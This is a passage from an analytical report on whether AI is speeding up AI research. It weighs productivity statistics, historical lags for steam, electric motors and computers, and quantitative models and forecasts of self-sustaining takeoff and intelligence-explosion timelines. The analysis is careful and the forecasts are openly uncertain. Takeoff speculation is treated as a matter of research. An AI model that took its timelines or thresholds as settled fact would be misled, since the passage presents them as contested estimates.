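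Bundled products raise a similar problem. A personal subscription to Microsoft 365 cost $70 a year from 2017, and in January 2025 Microsoft began offering AI features for another $30. Someone has to decide how much of the $30 buys a better product and how much is just a higher price.

Free AI services have no price to record. BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* describes an attempt to value free digital content as something users receive in exchange for seeing advertising or marketing. Counting this content would raise US productivity growth by 0.18 percentage points a year in 2022–2025, compared with 0.08 points in 1995–2022. The BEA thinks the increase is probably due to AI, but the estimate also covers other free content, such as ad-funded entertainment.

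### Why national TFP cannot show the pace of AI research

*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the AI industry contributed about $250 billion to US output in 2025, still less than 1% of GDP. Research and training accounted for about $110 billion of compute, or roughly 0.4% of GDP.

If AI made this research 50% more productive in a single year, national TFP growth would rise by about 0.2 percentage points (0.4% × 0.5), even if statisticians valued the additional discoveries correctly. Ordinary fluctuations are larger. In the BEA's data, average TFP growth in industries that make little use of AI fell from 0.47% a year before 2022 to −0.41% in 2022 and 2023.

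A small industry's productivity growth can show up in national statistics if statisticians can price its products well. Computers and electronics made up only about 1.5% of the US economy between 1997 and 2024 but produced more than a quarter of its TFP growth. Statisticians could measure this contribution because companies sell computers and official price indexes adjust for quality improvements. AI research is also a small part of the economy, but its output is hard to price.

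Official figures count higher spending on research and software as an input. According to the BEA, R&D capital contributed 0.12 percentage points a year to US growth in 1997–2021 and 0.24 in 2021–2024, while software's contribution rose from 0.19 to 0.29. TFP growth fell slightly, from 0.66% to 0.60%. These figures cover all kinds of research, including drug development, so they are weak evidence about AI companies.

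### Two attempts to find AI in the statistics

The BEA's accounts have no line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) lists the main gaps: which firms produce AI, how much businesses use free or bundled AI, what goes into producing it (such as data centres), and what it costs at constant quality. Errors in measuring any of these distort measured TFP. For example, if a law firm uses a free chatbot, its output may rise with no recorded increase in inputs, which makes its measured TFP too high. Measured TFP is too low if the firm uses AI to give better advice at the same price.

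Highfill and Samuels therefore looked for AI indirectly. They used business surveys to find the quarter of sectors with the largest share of firms using AI in 2022, then compared productivity growth in those sectors with growth elsewhere, before and after the end of 2021. TFP in the AI-intensive group grew about 2.1 percentage points a year faster than expected. When they chose the group by AI use in 2018 instead, the gap fell to 0.9 points and was not statistically significant.

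The larger result is hard to attribute to AI. Only 5.2% of firms in the surveys reported using AI in 2022, and another 24.6% didn't know whether they used it. A sector could be in the top group with just over 7% of its firms using AI. If those firms produced a tenth of a sector's output, their TFP would have to grow about 21 percentage points a year faster than other firms' to explain the gap. The comparison covers only two years after the change. The AI-intensive group also includes sectors such as information, real estate and education that could have done well for other reasons. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary and did not separate companies that make AI from companies that use it.

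In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) make the much bolder claim that AI is already visible in US productivity. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology that also makes it easier to invent other things. Hybrid corn is an older example of an invention that made further invention easier, because it gave breeders a method for developing better varieties for each region. The paper uses all software products and software research as a stand-in for AI, since AI mostly reaches businesses as software.

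They find that software accounted for half of the 2% average annual growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024, and for half of the 1.2-point acceleration compared with 2012–2017. A longer draft, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), separates two effects in the later period:

| Effect | Calculation | Contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Making software more efficiently | Industries with 6.3% of output, TFP growing 5.6% a year | 0.37 points |
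| Using more software per hour worked | An income share of 6.9%, software per hour growing nearly 10% a year | 0.67 points |

Nearly two-thirds of the contribution therefore comes from giving workers more software, which growth accounting treats as an input. The rest is TFP growth in the software industries.

The calculation is useful evidence about software, but it is weak evidence about AI because it covers all business software, including payroll systems and databases. It also starts in 2017, when very few firms used AI. The result is better read as a rough ceiling on what AI contributed through software than as an estimate of AI's effect. Bontadini and colleagues say that establishing a definite link to AI would take more research.

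Neither study can show whether AI is speeding up AI research. The data end in 2023 and 2024, before agents did much of the work at frontier companies, and both studies group those companies with thousands of other businesses. The BEA could build a separate account for AI, as it has done for the digital economy, and the US government has already surveyed companies about their spending on AI research. But a new account often takes years to develop, and one that valued AI research by its cost would not measure how much companies discovered.

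## Why did earlier technologies show up late, and will AI research be different?

Important technologies have taken a long time to appear in productivity figures, partly because statistics are slow and partly because steam engines, electric motors and computers needed decades to change how much people produced. Most of the causes of those decades-long delays are weaker inside an AI company, though AI companies have some delays of their own. Better AI could plausibly take one or two years to make progress visibly faster, but not several decades.

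### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) used Solow's method to calculate how much steam added to yearly growth in British output per worker. The calculation includes the growing stock of engines and railways and the falling cost of running them, but excludes wider effects on how people worked.

| Period | Steam engines (percentage points) | Railways (percentage points) | Total |
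|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam therefore contributed very little during the classic decades of the industrial revolution. In 1830 British steam engines provided about 160,000 horsepower, the same as water power, and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Water was still cheaper for many businesses.

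Watt's engine ran at low pressure and burned about two and a half times as much coal as the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century. High pressure required better boilers, which were not economical for textile mills until the 1840s. A horsepower of steam cost a typical Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870. Crafts puts the main effect on growth about 80 years after Watt's engine, and the version published a year later (Crafts 2004) puts the peak at about a hundred years.

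### Electric motors

Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881. Yet in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Devine (1983) calculated that their share had reached about 78% by 1929.

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay through how factories worked. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building and powered the machines. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some fuel but left the factory much as it was.

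The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how owners who no longer needed heavy overhead shafts could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. But few owners would demolish a working factory for this. Most waited until the 1920s, when electricity from regional utilities had become cheap and firms were investing heavily in new plants.

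Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew 0.5% a year between 1899 and 1919, then 5.3% a year in the following decade. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) attributes 0.98 percentage points of annual US growth in 1919–1929 to electricity, but only about 0.3 of that comes from the motors, the power stations and firms' efficiency in making them. The other 0.7 points are the estimated gains from reorganising factories.

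That larger number comes from comparing industries. Productivity growth rose more in industries that adopted unit drive more widely, and the relationship implies that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so the effect on the whole economy was about 0.7 points (2.4 × 0.3).

Unit drive would then explain half of the 4.8-point acceleration in manufacturing. David and Wright think the end of mass immigration from Europe was a second major cause. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, and employers became more careful about whom they hired and kept. Some industries may have changed their buildings and hiring at the same time, so the estimate for unit drive could include some of the effect of better hiring.

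### Computers

Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The blog post *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to a *New York Times* book review of 12 July that year. The mismatch he described became known as the productivity paradox.

The remark caught on because productivity growth had slowed badly. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that US total factor productivity grew 1.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and only 0.2% a year afterwards. Many people had expected computers to end the slowdown. Triplett reviews seven explanations for why they had not, including that computers were a small part of the economy, that nobody could measure the output of banks and insurers properly, and that computers were less useful than people thought.

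One of the seven is that people confuse the number of innovations with the rate of growth. An economy with twice as many products needs twice as many new ones each year to keep growing at the same percentage rate. An AI company can make the same mistake by concluding that efficiency must be growing faster because its staff are testing more ideas than ever.

David's answer to the paradox was that it was too early to judge. In a 1990 passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he points out that 1900 was about as far from Edison's first light bulb as 1990 was from the first microprocessor. The acceleration came about five years later. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, measured how much information technology (IT) contributed to growth in US business output.

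| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of computer hardware | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Hardware's share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Contribution of hardware (points a year) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Contribution of all IT capital (points a year) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.43% | 1.61% | 2.66% |

Growth in output per hour rose by 1.05 percentage points between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Businesses' growing use of IT accounted for 0.46 points of this increase, and more efficient production of computers and their chips accounted for another 0.26. Together, these two factors made up about two-thirds of the increase.

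Other economists disagreed at the time. Robert Gordon adjusted for the business cycle and for changes in price measurement, and credited the entire acceleration to the companies that made computers rather than to those that used them. Michael Kiley assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work, and in one version of his model the disruption was large enough that computers reduced growth by 0.27 points a year between 1985 and 1998. Oliner and Sichel replied that under this model, support and training costs would mostly disappear once the investment boom ended, which seems unlikely.

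*Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) added installation costs and intangible investment to the calculation and still found that IT was a key driver of the late-1990s acceleration. After 2000, IT investment fell, but productivity growth rose further, partly because firms with falling profits cut costs. The cause of a productivity boom can therefore change while the boom continues. According to METR, a similar change happened at Anthropic, where AI contributed less to the acceleration at the start than it did a year later.

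The table also suggests that the paradox was partly a misunderstanding. IT was already adding half a percentage point to yearly growth while economists were looking for its effects, but productivity growth was low for other reasons. Crafts argues that the real puzzle is why anyone expected more so soon. Steam never added as much to yearly growth as IT did in 1974–1990.

This comparison somewhat favours computers, because official US price indexes adjust for improvements in computers and no such indexes exist for steam engines or early motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points a year to IT's contribution. Without the adjustment, IT's contribution before 1995 would still be well above steam's but only about equal to electricity's.

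### Four causes of delay

The three histories involve different mixtures of the same causes.

| Cause | Steam | Electric motors | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small share of the economy | 1.5% of capital in 1830 | Under 5% of factory power in 1900 | 1.4% of income in 1991–1995 |
| Missing complementary inventions | Better boilers | Cheap power from regional utilities | Computer networks |
| Slow reorganisation | Little sign of it before 1850 | Factories designed around shafts | Staff training and new ways of working |
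| Mismeasurement | No price index adjusted for quality | No price index adjusted for quality | Poor measures of output in services |

An input's contribution to growth is its share of costs multiplied by its own growth rate. An input with a 1% share that grows 30% a year adds only 0.3 percentage points (0.01 × 30). With a 10% share, it would add 3 points. In the early 1990s, businesses' use of computers grew 17.5% a year, but computers made up only 1.4% of costs, so they added about a quarter of a point.

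How long a delay lasts depends on its cause. A small share stops mattering once firms spend enough on the new technology. Missing inventions can arrive at any time. Reorganisation has to wait until replacing old equipment is worth the cost. Mismeasurement can hide a real gain indefinitely, although the J-curve effect reverses once unmeasured investments start to yield returns.

Economists often treat such explanations as rivals. David argues in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* that several of them are likely to apply at once to a major new technology. That is a reasonable reading of electricity, but it makes the theory hard to test, because anyone can explain away almost any disappointing number by citing one of the four causes.

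### AI in the wider economy

Chad Syverson, one of the economists who worked out the J-curve, applied this history to AI in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group. Syverson calls AI "plausibly the newest general purpose technology", a category that includes electricity and the computer. Earlier ones raised yearly productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two.

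US output per hour grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate continued for a decade, income per person would be about 7% higher than at the old rate. But the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small, so Syverson doubts that AI alone started it, though AI may be contributing now.

Sectors where more firms use AI have tended to increase their contribution to productivity growth more, but the relationship is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, since its contribution rose a lot even though it uses little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky, and it is hard to see a good reason to exclude this one.

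More detailed figures look like the early years of a big investment boom. Sytsma compared the 2010s with the period since 2023 and found that the contribution of additional capital per hour worked to growth rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. A better-qualified workforce added 0.2 points, while total factor productivity improved only modestly. Firms have bought a lot of equipment, but these figures cover all capital, not just AI, and don't show how much better firms have become at using it.

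According to Syverson, official figures can understate productivity growth for well over a decade after a technology like AI appears. Weak productivity growth in the 2030 national statistics would therefore be poor evidence that AI had failed. But an AI company is a single organisation with its own records, so most of the reasons earlier technologies took decades to show up in the figures don't apply to it.

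### Why an AI company could be faster

The company that makes the AI is also its first user. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors from one firm and electricity from another, then find someone who could design a building to suit the motors. An AI company controls the model, the tools around it and the way its staff do research. If agents keep failing at one step of an experiment, researchers can tell the colleagues training the next model.

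Software also spreads much faster than machinery. British steam power per worker grew about 4% to 5% a year in the 19th century, and electric motors took about three decades to go from under 5% of American factory power to 78%. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in less than a year and a half, though coding is only part of research.

The small-share problem should also pass quickly. Suppose agents account for 0.1% of a company's research spending and their share doubles every month. It passes 1% in the fourth month and reaches 12.8% after seven months. Stationary steam engines took about a century after Watt's patent to reach about 2.5% of Britain's capital. Agent use at OpenAI was doubling roughly every month in 2026, so a small share may explain a weak effect there at the start of the year but is a poor explanation by the end.

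Old equipment is less of an obstacle too. Steam-powered factories stayed open because they still worked and the owners had already paid for them. A company has little reason to keep researchers on an old model once it has a better one that costs about the same to run. Anthropic and OpenAI now release new models every few months, so a company that chooses a bad model won't use it for long.

### Why it could still take a while

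Some equipment, such as chips and data centres, does last for years and is expensive to replace. Companies also depend on outside suppliers for chips and often for electricity. Sytsma expects the slow construction of power plants and transmission lines to limit how quickly AI spreads. American factories had a similar problem before cheap utility power arrived. A company cannot run all the extra experiments that agents help its researchers prepare until it gets more chips.

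People also have to review the agents' code, which is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company could let agents approve more of each other's changes. It would first need evidence that they catch serious mistakes, because a bug that ruins a large training run can outweigh the gains from several weeks of faster coding.

Habits may be a larger problem than they appear. A researcher who uses an agent to write the same experiment in an hour instead of a day, but still waits for the weekly meeting to discuss the result, is like a factory that used group drive, installing electric motors but keeping the shafts and belts. To get the full benefit, a team might have to let agents choose follow-up experiments overnight, divide its code into parts that agents can test separately, and hold fewer meetings. These changes don't require a new building, so they should take months rather than decades. But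 each new model may change which arrangement works best, and a team that has just rebuilt its tools around one model may have to rebuild them for the next.

The last source of delay is the time between a discovery and a finished model that uses it. Suppose agents help a researcher find a better model architecture in January. The schedule below is invented but fairly ordinary.

| Step | Duration | Months since discovery |
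|---|---|---|
| Tests at larger scale | 2 months | 2 |
| Waiting for the next large training run | 2 months | 4 |
| Main training run | 4 months | 8 |
| Post-training and safety tests | 2 months | 10 |

The discovery has no effect on a capability index until November. Agents can shorten some of these steps, but the training run takes about as long as before unless the company uses more chips or a more efficient method. Post-training improvements skip most of the schedule because developers can apply them to an existing model. The effect of faster research should therefore appear gradually, starting with tasks that benefit most from post-training, such as coding and mathematics.

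After the first improved model comes out, an analyst still needs about eight monthly releases to distinguish a doubled rate of progress from luck. If that model comes out ten months after AI starts to speed up research, the analyst can reliably detect the speedup about a year and a half after it starts. This might take less than a year at a company that relies mostly on post-training improvements, and more than two years at one that has to reorganise its teams first.

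### What a missing signal would prove

Anthropic's models are already improving faster than before, so the question there is what caused the acceleration. The lack of a visible acceleration matters more for OpenAI, which uses agents heavily but whose released models show no clear break in trend since 2024.

After one year, such an absence proves very little. Suppose someone gives even odds that AI has doubled a company's rate of progress. If it has, assume an index has a 30% chance of showing this within one year and a 95% chance within five years. Assume also that the index never shows a doubling that didn't happen. The probabilities should then change as follows.

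| Time without a signal | Calculation | Probability that AI doubled progress |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 year | (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5) | 41% |
| 5 years | (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) | 5% |

The 30% and 95% are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. One year without visible acceleration is very weak evidence against a doubling. It is stronger evidence against a very large effect, since a fivefold acceleration should stand out even in a few releases.

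Five years without a signal would be strong evidence against a doubling. By then the company would have replaced its models many times and probably most of its chips, and would have had plenty of time to change how its teams work. Slow reorganisation would be a convincing explanation only if someone could identify what was taking so long. Saturated benchmarks would be a better explanation, since they could hide an acceleration however long it lasted.

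But AI could have contributed to research even if progress stayed steady for five years. Between 1974 and 1990, IT provided nearly a third of the growth in American output per hour, even though that growth was much slower than before 1973. AI could similarly keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find.

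## What do the measurements imply for takeoff speed?

AI progress could double in speed and stay there, or each improvement could make the next one come sooner, in which case takeoff would be much faster. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that separates these cases. The data they had in September 2026 fell short of it by less than a factor of two, and Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains since then. Forecasters with much the same evidence give dates for full automation that range from 2027 to about 2040.

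### When progress pays for itself

Better algorithms make more capable models, and those models find better algorithms. With no new researchers or chips, this loop keeps speeding up when

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They equate a tenfold increase in effective compute with about 15 ECI points, so the last term is 6.5 (15 / ln 10).

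The middle term is then the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. It has to exceed 1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

The 15% is the increase in research effort that each point has required so far. When efficiency triples in a year, better methods add 6.5 × ln 3 = 7.1 points. Companies have tripled research effort to get those points, a rise of ln 3 = 1.10 in log terms, or 0.154 per point. AI can take over from hiring and chip purchases as the source of that growth only if each point raises research effort by at least as much as it took to gain the point.

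Cunningham and colleagues compare two dates to estimate how much uplift grows with each point of model score. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, nobody had clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet so, assuming no uplift at the first date, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%.

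A feedback loop of that strength amplifies progress but dies out. One extra ECI point raises research effort by 8.7%, which eventually adds another 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. AI can therefore more than double the effect of a human discovery without being able to sustain progress by itself, so a doubled pace at Anthropic is not evidence that the condition for self-sustaining progress holds.

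### How solid is the 9%?

Most corrections lower the estimate. Correcting the fourfold figure for the overconfidence found in METR's 2025 trial reduces it to 2.7-fold and the gain per point to 6%.

Labour uplift is also larger than the gain in research effort, because research effort includes experiment compute as well as labour. If labour has half the weight, the gain per point halves to about 4%. Applying both corrections lowers it to 3%.

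Cunningham and colleagues suggest another estimate that needs no survey. It multiplies the value of one ECI point, measured in inference compute, by the share of research spending that goes to running agents. They put that value at 0.15 to 0.30. A company that spends 10% of its research budget on agents would therefore gain 1.5% to 3% per point. Even at the top of the range, it would need to spend half its budget on agents to gain 15% per point.

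This probably understates the effect of better models, because it assumes that enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by the same assumption, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a better model can do work that no number of copies of the old model could do, there is no fixed exchange rate between the two.

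The average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points did nothing for research and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold itself moves with the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table keeps their other values.

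| Growth of efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% |

The uncorrected 9% passes if efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, but the 4% that allows for experiment compute fails in every row. The loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself in spring 2026, though this is far from certain.

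### From fourfold to twelvefold

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were estimating an average uplift of about twelvefold, up from fourfold. If research effort really tripled, its logarithm rose by ln 3 = 1.10. The threshold is a rise of 0.154 per ECI point, and 1.10 / 0.154 is 7.1, so the loop passed it only if Anthropic's models gained fewer than about 7 ECI points over the same period.

The best public score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a 7-point rise takes about six months. The two sets of polls were about seven months apart, which gives a rise of 8 points and a gain of 13% per point, just under the 15% threshold. Anthropic's own models probably improved faster. They gained about 17 points on the company's internal index in seven months, or 6% to 7% more effort per point, but that index has its own units, so the 15% threshold may not apply to it.

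If staff always overstate their uplift by the same factor, the ratio between the March and October figures doesn't change. With a factor of 1.5, for example, the true figures are 2.7 and 8, and the ratio is still three. But the March figure is a median and the October figure is an average, which a few very large answers can raise. If the October median was eight, the limit falls from 7 points to 4.5.

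Giving labour half the weight in research effort halves the limit to 3.6 points, while a return to research of 2.1 doubles it to 15. With both changes it is 7.5, close to the original value. The calculation can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, and a more careful poll wouldn't help much while the return to research is this uncertain.

### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra regards METR's assessment of Anthropic as the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. The argument is that more capable models will further speed up researchers, who will then build still more capable models. If this acceleration compounds, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

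The invented example below shows why compounding could take so little time, and how that depends on the amount of progress each doubling of the pace requires. Progress starts at twice its old pace. In the middle column, each further doubling requires as much progress as a year at the old pace produced. In the last column, each doubling requires twice as much progress as the one before.

| Change in pace | Same progress needed each time | Twice as much needed each time |
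|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 to 8 times | 3 months | 6 months |
| 8 to 16 times | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| 16 to 32 times | 0.75 months | 6 months |
| Total | 11 months | 24 months |

If each doubling required three times as much progress as the one before, successive doublings would take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and the acceleration would fade. METR has measured roughly one doubling at one company, and estimating how the required progress changes takes at least two. Cotra's extrapolation is therefore possible, but very little data supports it.

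In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They reach similar dates by several methods.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
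| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence, and a lot of it comes from one year at Anthropic. The February date also comes from a model that had just forecast poorly. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2 / 1.2). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that outcome a probability under 4%. Keeping the few runs that happened to get November right is reasonable if the model is sound and only its settings were wrong, but much less reasonable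 if its structure is wrong, and the group could not decide which was the case.

### Work that holds the rest back

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect automation to speed up economic growth only slowly because of "weak links", the tasks that machines still can't do and that limit the value of everything else. Chip factories and hospitals have many such tasks, but AI research may have fewer because so much of it happens on computers.

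Tadepalli builds weak links into a model of AI research itself. Even with unlimited AI labour, output in the model cannot exceed a ceiling of

(share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the people could produce alone.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The table compares this with a σ of zero, where every project needs the same fixed mix of tasks.

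| Tasks AI can do | Ceiling, fixed mix | Ceiling, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 366 |

Under either assumption, most of the gain comes late, as AI learns the last few kinds of task. Someone who watched only the first half of the process would see a modest speed-up and might expect it to stay modest.

A high ceiling matters only if there is enough AI labour to approach it. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers, and its chips can run agents that do as much work as another 400. Together they can do the work of at most 500 researchers, even if the agents learn more tasks, unless the company gets more work out of each chip. In this model, acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

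Tadepalli measures each as a return, and both returns have to be above 1. The capability return is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), so doubling cumulative research effort raises the ceiling about elevenfold (2^3.45). The efficiency return is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), so the same doubling multiplies the AI labour from each chip by 2.1. Both returns are above 1 in 49% of simulations, and the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80%.

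Tadepalli's 49% looks more favourable to acceleration than the 9% calculation, but the two calculations cover different situations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI adds to research now, while people and experiments still provide most of the effort. Tadepalli estimates what would eventually happen if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent rate. The loop could easily be too weak today and strong enough in two years. The 49% is probably somewhat high, though, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

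### Spurts and narrow gains

An acceleration can also start and then fade. AI helps most with parts of research where a computer can check the result, such as making a model cheaper to run, and less with inventing architectures. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute in a training run, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Making it 100 times as efficient gives a 1.98-fold gain, and no further improvement to that process can push the total gain past 2-fold.

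Cunningham and colleagues point out that during such a spurt, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration can hold for a while and then fail. An analyst who measured it while it held would be wrong to expect it to last. Company records of which algorithms agents have improved would help predict whether the acceleration will continue, since gains concentrated in a few easily checked areas are more likely to stop.

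Progress might also keep accelerating in a narrow set of abilities. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at running a hospital or deciding which scientific questions matter. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that AI will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. This would make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature.

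Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from AI's success in fields with checkable answers. Patel expects AI to have similar success in AI research, possibly within months, and automated research to then produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Narrow progress could spread this way if, for instance, agents trying only to raise benchmark scores discovered algorithms that learn a new job from a few examples.

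Existing measurements do little to settle the disagreement between Lambert and Patel. METR limited its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks, which would speed up whether the acceleration is narrow or broad. The ECI has the same problem because it consists of scorable benchmarks. Better evidence would come from work that has no known correct answer. For example, a study could track whether senior researchers increasingly prefer a model's choice of research direction to their own.

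### Feedback through chips and revenue

The loop discussed so far runs through software alone, with the number of chips fixed. In practice, better models also bring in money that companies spend on more chips and data. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) provides a general way to combine such loops, including those that run through hardware and the wider economy. Loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together.

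Cunningham and colleagues adapt this to their own model. In a rough version with their numbers, the software loop has a strength of 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56. The combined loop sustains itself when its total strength exceeds 1, so the other loops have to supply more than 0.44. Let e be the percentage rise in a company's revenue when effective compute rises 1%, and suppose the company's chips and data-centre spending grow in proportion to revenue. More training compute then adds e to the total. If chips make up 60% of research effort, more research compute adds 0.6e. The combined loop therefore sustains itself when 1.6e > 0.44, or when e is above about 0.27.

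AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If their effective compute has grown twelvefold a year, e is at most ln 3 / ln 12 = 0.44. It would be high enough if better models caused at least about 60% of the revenue growth. They may have caused less, because many new customers are only now discovering what older models could do. Investors also fund much of the companies' spending, so budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as sales.

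The revenue loop is slower than the software loop because data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies also can't grow much faster than their customers' economy forever. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The revenue loop could keep an acceleration going for several years, but it is unlikely to produce Cotra's one-year takeoff.

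### What forecasters expected in 2025

In August 2025, METR published forecasts by eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

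Threefold acceleration on this definition is very large. If effective compute used to grow twelvefold a year, it would now have to grow 1,728-fold (12³) a year.

Whether the world is close to that depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and METR's estimate for all developers implies a further 1.4-fold acceleration since October 2025. Multiplying these gives 2.7 times the earlier pace, which is close to three. However, reasoning models probably caused much of the acceleration, and the faster pace would have to last two years. But at 15 points per tenfold increase, 1,728-fold growth means gaining 49 ECI points a year, while the public frontier has been gaining 14.

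The two answers conflict because the ECI rose more slowly before 2024 than estimates of effective compute from that period imply. METR's question relied on a hypothetical panel of experts to compare old and new models, and the panel would find this difficult.

The participants also considered how their forecasts should change if AI beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. In that case, the medians rose to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, so the two groups nearly agreed. They thought success on day-long tasks should change their forecasts little. A substantial acceleration actually arrived while OpenAI's agents, working without help, still failed most four-to-eight-hour tasks. AI that assists people can apparently speed up research well before it can do a month-long project, so a forecaster who waited for that milestone would have recognized the acceleration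 late.

The groups disagreed much more about consequences. The experts' median estimates were over 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The exact numbers mean little with only 18 participants, but better measurement of AI progress would probably not resolve this part of the disagreement.

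Forecasts of speed have since moved closer together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gives more than 50%. They agree that the difference is not huge and that either probability would justify serious preparation. Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040.

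### Small errors near the threshold

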